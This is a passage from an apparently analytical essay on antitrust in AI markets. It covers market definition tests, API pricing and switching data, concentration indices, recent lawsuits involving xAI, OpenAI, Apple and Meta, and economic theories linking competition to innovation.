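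When the margin is wider, a smaller loss of sales is enough to make the price rise unprofitable. The critical loss is 14.3 percent at a margin of 30 percent, and 5.9 percent at a margin of 80 percent. Defendants with wide margins like this result because it seems to imply a broad market in which their own share is small. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro answered in 2003 that a wide margin also suggests that customers do not leave easily, since otherwise the firm would have cut its price. A profit-maximizing firm with a 60 percent margin faces an elasticity of 1/0.6, or 1.67, so it loses 1.67 percent of its sales when it raises its price by 1 percent. If it alone raised its price by 5 percent, it would lose about 8.3 percent of its sales. But if a third of the departing customers went to other frontier APIs, which the hypothetical monopolist also owns, the monopolist's net loss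 would be 5.6 percent. That is below the critical loss, so the candidate market would pass.

So it matters a great deal where customers go, as well as how many leave. But the reply depends on the firm setting its price to maximize current profit. An AI developer that keeps its price low to win users may have customers who are much less willing to leave than its margin suggests.

### Falling prices, monthly upgrades and free products

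The arithmetic needs a stable price for a stable product, and AI has neither. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Buyers could easily miss an overcharge when prices fall that fast. Suppose competition would have cut a price from $10 to $6 within a year, and a monopolist lets it fall only to $6.30. The buyer overpays by 5 percent but sees a price cut of 37 percent. The right comparison is with the price that competition would have produced, which nobody can observe.

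The measured fall in price also depends on what the analyst holds constant. OpenRouter's customers paid roughly the same average price per token throughout 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a 600-fold fall, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. This compares an early model that was expensive for everyone with one of the cheapest later ones. Du found no clear decline among flagship models, but this is partly because Du sorted models into tiers by price and counted only those above $5 per million tokens as flagships, so a flagship that became cheap dropped out of the tier.

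The amount of work done per token varies between models. Moonshot charged half as much per output token for Kimi K3 as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the saving on a finished job was much smaller. Taboga explains that K3 is verbose and used about twice as many tokens as the median model on a standard set of tests.

Developers of closed models compete more by improving them than by cutting prices. Demirer and colleagues found that fewer than 2 percent of closed-model prices changed in a typical week. Developers usually released a better version at the old price. Of the ten models that OpenRouter's customers used most in December 2025, none had existed that February. Most products in the candidate market would therefore be replaced before a year-long price rise ended. An analyst could define the product as any model up to, say, six months behind the frontier, and let the list of models change.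 But then whether fast followers were in the market would depend on a cutoff of a few months.

Testing whether users would leave after a 5 percent price rise doesn't work for a free chatbot, because 5 percent of zero is zero. In its 2024 notice on market definition, the European Commission offers an alternative, which is to ask whether users would leave after a small but lasting fall in quality. For a chatbot, that could mean slower answers, tighter limits or more advertising. But there is no agreed measure of a 5 percent loss of quality, and Demirer and colleagues warn that a one-point gain on a benchmark may be worth more at one end of the scale than at the other. Judge Amit Mehta cited more practical evidence when he ruled in 2024 that Google had monopolized internet search. In a 2020 internal study, Google had found that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing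 search revenue. AI companies test changes on their users all the time, so similar records probably exist for chatbots.

The critical-loss formula also works poorly for free users. If a user brings in no revenue and costs money to serve, the margin is negative, and the firm is better off losing that user. Almost any group of chatbots with such users would pass the test, so it could not help to choose between a narrow market and a wide one.

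An existing monopoly distorts the test in the other direction. In *United States v. du Pont* (1956), du Pont made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States. But the Supreme Court defined the market as all flexible packaging, in which cellophane had less than 20 percent, because buyers moved readily between wrapping materials. Critics pointed out that a monopolist raises its price until buyers start to leave, and at that price even poor substitutes look like good ones. Treating such switching as evidence of a broader market is known as the cellophane fallacy.

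There is a real risk in AI that a test based on a 5 percent price rise will start from a monopoly price and make the market look too broad. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost nearly 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Part of that gap may reflect quality that the benchmarks miss, or better support and security. If another part is monopoly profit, buyers who switch from closed models to open ones may be reacting to a price that is already too high. Conversely, a developer that sells below cost may appear to have a narrower market than it does, because few customers will leave after a 5 percent rise from a subsidized price. To run the test properly, an economist would need to know whether today's price is too high or too low, which is much of what the economist set out to learn.

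### How buyers respond to price

Demirer and colleagues made the most careful estimate of demand by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. Using 32,539 daily observations, they found that a host lost about 1.1 percent of its usage when it raised its price by 1 percent. When they ignored differences between models, the estimate was half as large, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use anyway.

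The elasticity of 1.1 cannot be used directly in the critical-loss test, because it measures how customers move between sellers of an identical product in the short run. It also leaves out closed models, whose prices barely vary between hosts. The figure looks too low as well, since a host facing an elasticity of 1.1 would maximize its profit at a margin of about 90 percent. That is hard to believe when many competitors, sometimes more than twenty, sell the same model. Customers probably take time to react and would move more over the test's one-year period. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, partly by price, so the figure does not reflect only buyers' decisions.

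*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) plots each model's price against its total use, based on OpenRouter's internal records of more than 100 trillion tokens. The line through the points was almost flat, and a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. The paper concludes that demand is relatively insensitive to price. But every point on the plot is a different model, and customers pay more for Claude than for a tiny model from IBM because Claude can do more. To measure price sensitivity, one has to change the price while quality stays the same, as Demirer and colleagues tried to do.

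Both studies miss a large part of the market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. The data exclude people who chat with ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from a model's developer, and firms that run models on their own machines. Demirer and colleagues checked some of their results against records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers include more large companies. But the closed models on Azure came mainly from OpenAI and xAI during the study period, so a company that bought Claude elsewhere could look like a loyal OpenAI customer.

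Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 62 percent in January 2026 and 23 percent in July 2026. Their volume still grew almost fortyfold over the whole period, because OpenRouter's total traffic grew more than a hundredfold.

However, a share of tokens can differ greatly from a share of spending because closed models charge more. Taboga cites average 2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, 23 percent of the tokens would still account for about 71 percent of the spending, compared with 93 percent in January 2026. This estimate is rough because prices have changed and some of the remaining traffic goes to closed models from other companies. But a lawyer for a leading lab would certainly want market share measured in tokens, since that makes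 the lab's share look smaller, while the other side would want it measured in dollars.

### Buyers who use several models

Large companies often buy from several developers at once. In one survey compiled in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026), 81 percent of 100 very large companies were using or testing at least three model families in January 2026, up from 68 percent in mid-2025. But in another survey in the paper, only 11 percent of teams had changed provider over a year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier.

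Costa infers that companies treat the leading labs as complements, each suited to different jobs. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, at first used only OpenAI's models. It added Anthropic's and Google's after finding in its own tests that Gemini was best at drafting and an OpenAI model was best at pre-trial analysis. If customers would not swap one model for another in a given job, each job might be a separate market.

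The 11 percent figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A company with three contracts can move a tenth of its queries after a price rise without changing providers, and a shift of that size would exceed the critical loss of 7.7 percent. It is unclear how many companies do this. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90 percent of their work to a single model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Demirer and colleagues found that it took users almost one for one from Claude 3.5 and hardly any from OpenAI or Google. This suggests that some of Anthropic's customers regard rival models as poor substitutes, although customers may respond differently to a price rise than to a new release.

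Users are not locked in either. About 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet through OpenRouter in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that later groups left faster. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, though a 5 percent saving might not have been worth the trouble. Rivals also do little to restrain a supplier's price if they lack the capacity to serve customers who leave it. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand.

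### Candidate markets in the AI stack

These difficulties leave a good deal of choice at every layer, and a firm's apparent power changes with it.

| Product | A narrow market | A wider market | What widening does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | AI chips sold to outside buyers | All AI chips, including those Google makes for its own use | Lowers Nvidia's share |
| Cloud compute | Large linked clusters that can train a frontier model | All rented computing, or companies' own data centres too | Adds many suppliers |
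| Model APIs | Closed frontier models | All models, including open-weight ones | Lowers the leading labs' shares, more in tokens than in revenue |
| Consumer chatbots | Stand-alone chatbots | AI answers inside search engines, phones and social apps as well | Lowers OpenAI's share and raises Google's and Meta's |
| Coding agents | AI tools for writing software | All business spending on language models | Lowers Anthropic's share |

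There is a good case for defining markets narrowly for chips and cloud compute. A developer that needs tens of thousands of connected accelerators cannot get them from small web-hosting firms. But chips that Google keeps rather than sells may limit Nvidia's market power, because Google can rent them out or use them to serve customers who would otherwise have bought models trained on Nvidia's chips.

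The right market boundary for model APIs may depend on the job. Most customers do not use the best model. In December 2025, 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter went through models scoring about 0.6 or less on an index where the leader scored more than 0.7. Older and open models can restrain prices for work that weaker models can do, but they have much less effect on prices for jobs that only the best models can finish. Customers with those jobs may have only a few firms to choose from.

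Anthropic's apparent position in AI coding depends heavily on the sample. According to Costa, Anthropic had 54 percent of business spending on AI coding in 2025, compared with 40 percent of business spending on all language models. On OpenRouter, large numbers of programmers had moved from Claude to xAI's cheap Grok Code Fast 1 that autumn. Costa's figures would support a claim that Anthropic was close to dominance in coding under EU law, while the OpenRouter data would suggest that it had just lost its lead.

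### A concentration index from enterprise spending

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of four equal firms scores 2,500. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the American antitrust agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800.

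Shares of enterprise spending on language models, as Costa reports them, give the following figures.

| Developer | 2023 share | Squared | 2025 share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 2,500 | 27% | 729 |
| Anthropic | 12% | 144 | 40% | 1,600 |
| Google | 7% | 49 | 21% | 441 |
| Total | 69% | 2,693 | 88% | 2,770 |

The index was at least 2,693 in 2023 and at least 2,770 in 2025, well above 1,800 in both years. These are minimums because they leave out the other suppliers, which held the remaining 31 percent in 2023 and 12 percent in 2025. If a single firm had held all of the remainder, the index would have been 3,654 in 2023 and 2,914 in 2025, so these shares don't show whether concentration rose or fell.

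The index also does not show that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Teece would consider this change of leader most important, because it suggests that no firm's lead is safe. Khan would more likely focus on the rise in three firms' combined share from 69 to 88 percent. The merger rule is strict at this level of concentration. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares to the index, so if Anthropic had bought a rival with just 2 percent of the market in 2025, the index would have risen by 160 points and the deal would have been presumptively unlawful.

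The shares come from surveys by Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its November 2025 survey covered about 500 American business decision-makers. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 very large companies and found OpenAI's models in production at 78 percent of them and Anthropic's at 44 percent. Each firm's survey ranks the company it invested in first. Costa notes these conflicts of interest and adds that the surveys measure different things, since many companies may use OpenAI a little while spending more on Anthropic. A separate panel of about 1,000 companies, which Costa describes as independent, also found that more companies used OpenAI, about 85 percent compared with 55 percent for Anthropic. None of these sources covers consumers, among whom OpenAI has the most subscribers.

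Du reaches a more optimistic conclusion using different shares. Du estimates that the HHI for the whole market in paid model use fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. Du says the market is now only "moderately concentrated" and sees less urgency for antitrust action. But Du's threshold for high concentration, 2,500, comes from the agencies' 2010 guidelines, and 2,086 is still highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines. Du also had no data on sales volumes and estimated the shares indirectly. The decline is plausible, given how many developers have entered since 2023, but a court could not rely on the exact level.

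A high HHI does not always mean market power. Demirer and colleagues calculated the index for separate uses on OpenRouter, but stressed that they were not proposing these as antitrust markets. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation scored nearly 8,000, yet translators paid just $0.17 per million tokens and used the least capable models of any group. Many developers could supply a model good enough for translation, so the leading one would probably lose its customers if it charged much more.

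### xAI's 80 percent

In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to monopolize the markets for smartphones and generative AI chatbots. The plaintiffs put ChatGPT's share of chatbots at 80 percent or more and asked for billions of dollars. Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement had never been exclusive.

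Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November 2025. At that stage an American judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so xAI did not have to prove the 80 percent figure. At trial it would have to specify what the figure measures. A share of visits to chatbot websites would differ from a share of subscription revenue, and both would fall if the market included the AI answers in Google's search results. It is also unclear how to treat Microsoft's Copilot, which competes with ChatGPT in a market for chatbots but has relied on OpenAI's models, which makes it a customer in a market for models.

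The court may never examine Apple's part in this. In September 2026 X and xAI, by then both owned by Musk's SpaceX, asked to drop their claims against Apple. A voluntary dismissal is not a finding for either side (Constantin 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). OpenAI asked to see the settlement, but the court refused because it considered the terms irrelevant to the remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The monopolization claims against OpenAI were still pending at that point, and with Apple gone they depend even more on whether stand-alone chatbots are a market.

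The European Union could regulate this kind of arrangement without settling that question. Its Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the ten kinds of service it can cover. The Commission designates services, usually because they have enough users, and does not have to prove dominance in a relevant market. So far it has not designated any assistant. In March 2026, European broadcasters asked it to include assistants such as Apple's Siri under a provision for important services that fall short of the user thresholds. In an April review, the Commission called the law "well-suited" to AI and proposed no amendment.

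### A market that moved before judgment

The FTC lost its case against Meta because the judge rejected the agency's definition of the market. The agency had sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It said Meta monopolized "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta's main rivals were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. This definition excluded TikTok and YouTube.

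Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. By then, friends' posts accounted for only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram. They spent much of the rest watching short videos from strangers, which they could also find on TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg looked closely at what people did when an app was unavailable. Indians used Facebook and Instagram more after their government banned TikTok, and when Meta's apps broke down in 2021, many users turned to TikTok and YouTube. An economist working for Meta had also paid people to spend less time on its apps and recorded where they went instead. Boasberg concluded that adding TikTok alone to the market was enough to defeat the FTC's case.

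The date at which Meta's power was measured mattered as much as the market's boundaries. The FTC sued under a statute that lets it seek an injunction against a firm that is breaking the law or is about to. Boasberg therefore required proof that Meta had monopoly power at the time of judgment, and did not need to decide whether Meta had it years earlier. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

An enforcer could use the same kind of evidence against an AI developer. When a chatbot goes down for a few hours, records from rival services would show where its users went. Those records would help identify the products that belong in the market, though they would not show how many users would leave after a 5 percent price rise. The timing rule is a bigger obstacle. If the FTC had sued OpenAI in 2023 over its 50 percent share of enterprise spending, that share would have been 27 percent by 2025. A private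 plaintiff seeking damages, as xAI is, can rely on the market as it stood when the harm occurred.

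## Should competition be judged by today's prices or by the race to innovate?

Judge Boasberg measured Meta's market power on a single date. Scholars who emphasize dynamic competition distrust such measurements because much of what buyers gain from an AI market comes from models that do not exist yet. A court that accepted this argument would need to know whether a profitable market leader speeds up or delays the next model, and economists have disagreed since the 1940s about how such firms affect innovation.

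### Does monopoly help or hinder invention?

Schumpeter argued in 1942 that temporary monopoly pays for innovation. A developer spends money on research before it knows whether anyone will buy the product. If rivals could copy a new model on the day it came out, they would push its price down to the cost of running it, and the developer would never recover its research spending. The developer is rewarded for that risk with high profits until somebody builds something better. Teece (2024), in *Understanding Dynamic Competition*, points out that Schumpeter held almost opposite positions at different times, and that people mostly remember the later one, that innovation needs big firms with some monopoly power.

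The economist Kenneth Arrow reached a different conclusion in 1962, that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry would. Suppose buyers want 100 − P units of a product at a price of P dollars, each unit costs $60 to make, and an invention would cut that to $30. A secure monopolist charges $80, sells 20 units and earns $400. With the invention it would charge $65, sell 35 units and earn $1,225, so the invention is worth $825 to it. In a competitive industry the price is $60 and nobody makes a profit. An inventor there could charge just under $60, sell 40 units and earn about $1,200, all of it new. If the research costs $1,000, it is worth doing for the inventor in the competitive industry but not for the monopolist. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it was already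 making.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the answer changes if a challenger might get the invention first. The challenger would undercut the monopolist and take away its $400. The monopolist would now earn $1,225 with the invention and nothing without it, while the challenger would earn $1,200 or nothing, so the monopolist has slightly more reason to invest. Arrow's monopolist, which was slow to invest, faced no such threat. Arrow also assumed that the inventor has a perfect property right in the invention, which, as Teece notes, sets aside the copying that worried Schumpeter.

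Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, built Schumpeter's idea into a model of growth in 1992. In the model, each innovator earns a monopoly profit until the next one replaces it. Fiercer competition shrinks that profit and so reduces research. In 2005 they and three co-authors showed how competition could also increase research. For example, two firms with equally good technology might each earn $30 million if competition is mild and $5 million if it is fierce. If one pulled ahead, it would earn $50 million and the other would earn nothing. Pulling ahead would therefore add $20 million to a firm's profit under mild competition and $45 million under fierce competition, so fierce competition gives level firms more reason to innovate and escape their rival. But it discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because catching up would earn it only $5 million,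 compared with $30 million under mild competition.

When competition is mild, firms that fall behind soon catch up, and evenly matched firms have little incentive to pull ahead. Most industries are therefore evenly matched, and more competition makes them innovate faster. When competition is already fierce, most industries have a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition slows innovation. Innovation therefore rises with competition and then falls, in an inverted U. The 2005 paper found this shape among British firms between 1973 and 1994, using patents to measure innovation. Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relationship in American data, so the curve is a poor guide to any particular industry.

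Carl Shapiro, who co-wrote the reply on profit margins and market definition, argued in 2012 that Arrow and Schumpeter were compatible. Innovation depends on contestability, which means that a firm can win or lose a lot of business depending on whose product is better, and on appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can protect from imitators. Arrow had explained the importance of contestability, and Schumpeter the importance of appropriability. Shapiro added synergies, since two firms with complementary skills may invent more together than apart. A court can ask how a particular merger or contract affects each of these three factors without first deciding whether monopoly is good for innovation in general.

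### What a dynamic analysis asks of a court

Petit and Teece regard the Schumpeter–Arrow debate as unresolved and largely irrelevant. They want authorities to examine where a firm's profits come from, and they divide rents, meaning profits beyond what a firm needs to stay in business, into Schumpeterian, Ricardian and monopoly rents. A lab that charges a lot for the best coding model earns a Schumpeterian rent, which should shrink when a rival matches the model. If the lab also signed a cheap electricity contract years ago, it earns a Ricardian rent, the return on owning something scarce. Profit that lasts because rivals cannot get chips or customers is a monopoly rent. One company can easily earn all three, and separating them in its accounts would take an economist a good deal of work.

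Teece describes the monopolist worth pursuing as one that earns high profits, does not innovate, and is protected from new entrants, so it could stay ahead without improving its product or cutting its price. This description seems too narrow. Microsoft kept improving its browser in the 1990s while keeping Netscape's away from users, so enforcers who required an absence of innovation might not have pursued it.

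Chilson, in *Comments of the Abundance Institute*, applied the approach to AI after a Justice Department workshop in May 2024. The institute is a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. Chilson would keep market shares as part of the evidence and add the parties' technical and organizational capabilities, the firms that could redirect their capabilities into the market, and products in development. For a frontier lab, that would mean looking at its compute contracts, its experimental results and how quickly it has matched rivals' releases. Meta's share of enterprise spending in 2025 was somewhere in the last 12 percent, but a court that also looked at its chips and research budget might have expected the near-frontier model it released the following April.

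Chilson's best example is ChatGPT's effect on web search. Google's search page offers links, which leave room for advertisements, and users' clicks help Google rank the results. A chatbot gives a single answer, which leaves no room for advertisements and produces no such clicks. In 2022 few lawyers would have listed OpenAI among Google's competitors in search, yet ChatGPT threatened the way Google earned money. Chilson concludes that innovation causes competition at least as much as competition causes innovation, and that enforcers who ignore disruptive entry will misjudge a market.

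Others who think in these terms are less confident that the race will continue by itself. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, describe strong, dynamic competition among today's models but see a role for legal institutions in preventing a few companies from halting it. Their reason, given in the Network Law Review, is increasing returns from the data loop that Narechania described and from the revenue that more users bring for the next training run. According to CWI's *The competitive battleground between foundation models*, Schrepel said in a talk that regulators have a better chance of keeping an oligopoly dynamic than of creating a market of many small firms. Under that policy, the HHI could stay high indefinitely, and an authority would judge its success by whether the leader kept changing. The reasoning depends on the loop from users to better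 models, which Goldstein and Salib dispute, though the link between revenue and the next training run is harder to deny.

Teece has also proposed tests for a large firm's purchase of a young rival, which Chilson would adapt to AI investments and partnerships. The purchase is worrying if:

- the buyer has monopoly power;
- the target's technology works;
- the target has a proven way to make money from it;
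- its leaders could carry the business on for at least five to ten years, or it has a credible plan to replace them;
- the technology would disrupt the buyer's main source of revenue;
- it would make the buyer's skills obsolete, where a complementary technology would add to them;
- no other young rival is in a similar position.

If a plaintiff had to prove all of these, courts would block few acquisitions. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue when Facebook bought it in 2012, so it had no proven way to make money. The last condition would also allow a dominant firm to buy one of two promising challengers, and perhaps to buy the other later using a different argument.

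### Could this excuse any incumbent?

Teece admits that there is no general agreement on what the framework involves or how to apply it, and Chilson admits that it is difficult to put into practice. This is a bigger problem for plaintiffs than for defendants, because a dominant firm can nearly always name a possible challenger and a promising project of its own, and a plaintiff can hardly prove that both will fail. An example of where this can lead is *Antitrust Needs to Catch Up with the Pace of Technology* (2025), in which the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes market leadership as "always temporary in a digital world". Yet Judge Mehta found that Google's share of American search queries had risen from 80 percent in 2009 to almost 90 percent in 2020. AI has since become a real threat to Google, but a theory that treats eleven years of growing dominance as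 temporary could excuse almost any dominant firm.

Chilson replies that the usual tests are predictable because they leave out what matters most. That is a fair criticism of market shares, but it gives judges no way to decide a case. The approach has better support in cases where authorities have used it against large firms. Britain's competition authority ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, partly because Giphy had begun to sell advertising and might have grown into a rival. The British tribunal that reviewed the case in 2022 took its definition of dynamic competition from Teece and his co-authors. In 2017 the European Commission made DuPont sell most of its pesticide research organization before it could merge with Dow. The Commission had counted the companies able to take a new pesticide from discovery to market, compared their patents, and read internal plans to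 cut research after the merger.

So an authority can prove dynamic harm if the documentary evidence is strong enough. But in both cases the authority made the first decision itself, and a court could only review it. An American agency has to persuade a judge, who also hears the defendant's experts.

### Who paid for AI's progress?

Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power may be good for AI. If the four or so firms at the frontier earn unusually high profits, those profits reward the investment that produced the best models, and fast followers soon compete them away, so the leaders have to innovate again. They suggest that the current level of concentration "might be near-optimal" and that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best policy for now might be to do nothing. They would especially avoid utility regulation, because it would require the government to choose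 a technical direction when leading researchers disagree about which one will work.

In Aghion and Howitt's early model, more market power brings more research. The model has been cited for the idea of a "sweet spot" between too much and too little competition, but that idea comes from a later paper. "Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" (2005) describes a curve on which innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition. Even if that curve holds for AI, nobody has measured where on it the industry stands.

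The record since 2023 supports part of their case. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model at some point. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 when it released the model in 2025, cut that to $2 in June, and charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August, so much of the drop was an ordinary price cut on an existing model. Google's behaviour fits both halves of Arrow's example. It invented the transformer but had a search business to protect, and it hurried only after a start-up released the chatbot that made the technology famous and the threat became real. Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, said on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025) that search companies now put AI answers first even at the expense of paid search, and she suspects they are afraid of becoming the next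 Kodak.

The way frontier AI has been financed fits the argument less well. Goldstein and Salib themselves report that frontier developers were running at a loss and spending hundreds of billions of dollars of investors' money on research. OpenAI's funding round of February 2026 raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Profits from market power in AI models did not pay for this progress, though some of the money came from profits in other markets, including cloud computing, chips and Google's search monopoly. DeepSeek, whose cheap training methods were among the most influential advances of the period, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and gives its models away.

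Investors may still have been paying for the prospect of market power, as Schumpeter would expect. Goldstein and Salib elsewhere describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1 percent as profit, which they call a poor return for investors. If investors had expected that outcome, they would probably have put in much less. Innovation seems to need some hope of a large reward, and the labs have had that hope without the law protecting anyone's lead. If a court stopped a leading lab from locking up chips or customers, the lab would still be rewarded for having a better model.

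### AI as an input the whole economy buys

Goldstein and Salib weigh high prices against future innovation but do not work out the effects of those prices. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), both former chief economists of the Justice Department's antitrust division, work out these effects in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* for a country that imports all its AI from one foreign supplier.

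The main model has two sectors. Sector A, which could be teaching or care, employs skilled and unskilled workers and does not use AI. In sector B, many firms sell slightly different products, and those that adopt AI stop employing unskilled workers. The AI supplier charges each adopting firm a usage fee, u, on each unit the firm produces and an access fee, φ, just for having the technology. A price per token resembles the usage fee, and a fixed annual licence resembles the access fee.

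A usage fee raises the cost of every unit, and firms pass that on in their prices. An access fee adds to each firm's fixed costs, so fewer firms can survive and buyers have less variety. Both fees go abroad, which lowers national income.

The supplier cannot charge whatever it likes, because a firm can refuse AI and go on employing people. Let d be the unit cost of a firm that refuses, s the skilled labour that an adopting firm still needs for each unit (in dollars), K a firm's other fixed costs, and σ a measure of how readily buyers switch between products. Firms adopt AI only if

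u ≤ d × (K/(K + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s.

Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier, and show that a monopolist will typically set its fees right on it. Suppose d is $10, s is $4 and σ is 5. With wages and national income held fixed, the frontier gives these combinations:

| Access fee | Highest usage fee | Unit cost in sector B | Number of firms | Price index, adjusted for variety |
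|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $10.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Half of K | $5.04 | $9.04 | 67 | 100 |
| Equal to K | $4.41 | $8.41 | 50 | 100 |

If a regulator capped the usage fee at $5.04, the supplier could add an access fee of half of K without losing a customer. Prices in the sector would fall by about 10 percent, and a third of the firms would disappear. Buyers would be no better off, because in this example the loss of variety exactly cancels the benefit of lower prices. In the full model, wages and incomes also change, so the two effects may not cancel exactly. Athey and Scott Morton still conclude that capping one fee shifts profit to the other, and that a government would have to regulate both.

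The "double harm" falls on the workers whom AI displaces. For example, an unskilled worker earns $100 and can buy a basket of goods that costs $100. Cheap AI arrives, displaced workers crowd into sector A, and the worker's pay falls to $85. The basket now costs $90, so the worker can buy about 6 percent less than before. The supplier then raises its fees until the basket costs $96, and the loss grows to 11 percent. The higher fees do not lead firms to hire workers back, because adoption here is all or nothing, and no firm returns to its old methods until the fees cross the frontier. Displacement does restrain the supplier a little, because lower unskilled pay makes refusing AI cheaper, which reduces d and the highest fee.

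The harm from higher fees depends on how easily sector A can substitute skilled for unskilled workers. If it can do so easily, both groups lose. If it needs them in nearly fixed proportions, higher fees can help unskilled workers, because sector B shrinks and releases the skilled colleagues they need.

Athey and Scott Morton present this as a research agenda and do not test it on data. Their main model also assumes a monopoly from the start, although Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, the editors of the conference volume, credit the paper in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* with showing how fixed costs, network effects and data lead to concentration. Four or five competing labs, with open-weight models a few months behind, would push the fees well below the frontier, and Athey and Scott Morton accept that open models and fast followers could do this. The model also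 fits the United States less well than a country with no leading labs, because most of the leading labs are American and much of the profit would stay in the country. The most important omission for the dispute with Teece is that the supplier does no research, so lower fees cannot delay a better AI model. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that limiting profits too severely might weaken the incentive to innovate, but they leave the question open.

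Tucker's *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025) is the published response to that paper. On the podcast she said that the effect on welfare depends on how AI companies end up making money. People who fear a monopolist assume a subscription whose price can rise without limit. In the late 1990s people worried that Microsoft would charge firms such as Disney for a prominent place in its browser's menu of "channels". The channels vanished, and advertising paid for much of the web instead. If advertising comes to pay for AI as well, the harm to users will depend on how much they dislike ads, and will vary more from person to person than the harm from a high price would.

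Her point is a good one for consumer chatbots, but it weakens this model less, because the customers here are businesses. Tucker treats sales to businesses as a separate case, where the outcome depends on competition among the AI suppliers and among their customers. That is close to what Athey and Scott Morton study. She also remarked that many AI firms now charge a usage fee for each query because their own costs arise that way. Tucker has consulted for many technology companies, as she discloses in *How does competition policy need to change in a world of AI* (2024).

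### Where the answers differ

Below-cost pricing looks good if a court considers only today's prices. If a leading lab loses $3 billion a year by selling below cost, its customers save most of that amount. But a smaller lab that has to match the price may lose the revenue it needed for its next model. A court concerned with the race to innovate would want to know how good that model would have been. It would also have to consider who was cutting the price, since a newcomer often sells at a loss to win its first customers, and stopping it would protect the incumbent.

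Athey and Scott Morton describe another danger that neither court would see at first. If firms give up their old methods while AI is cheap, the skills and suppliers they relied on may be expensive to rebuild. In the example above, if the cost of working without AI rose from $10 to $12, the highest usage fee a supplier could charge would rise from $6 to $8. The supplier could recover its early losses this way even if it had not driven out any rivals.

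Exclusive compute deals tend to produce the opposite disagreement. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and was for several years its exclusive cloud provider. A court focused on current prices might object to a deal that ties up scarce chips, because rival labs would pay more for the rest and pass the cost on, while a court focused on innovation might approve it because it funded a challenger to Google. In Shapiro's terms, exclusivity can raise appropriability and create synergies while it reduces contestability. The balance depends on how much of the available compute the deal covers and for how long. A two-year contract for 5 percent of the large clusters could finance a new lab with little harm to its rivals, but a ten-year contract for half of them might leave the lab without rivals.

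Blocking entry is harmful by either standard, because it keeps prices up now and removes a reason to improve the product later. At a Stanford conference in 2025, Athey said that AI start-ups were finding it too hard to get their products onto today's phones, and that a new maker of mobile devices was as likely to appear as at any time in 15 years. SIEPR's *The next battleground in antitrust?* also reports her view that if Microsoft had bought Netscape, it could have used the browser to stop Apple from growing, and perhaps to kill Google. Teece describes a harmful monopolist as one protected from entry, among other things, and even AEI would have enforcers act against conditions that genuinely shield firms from competition.

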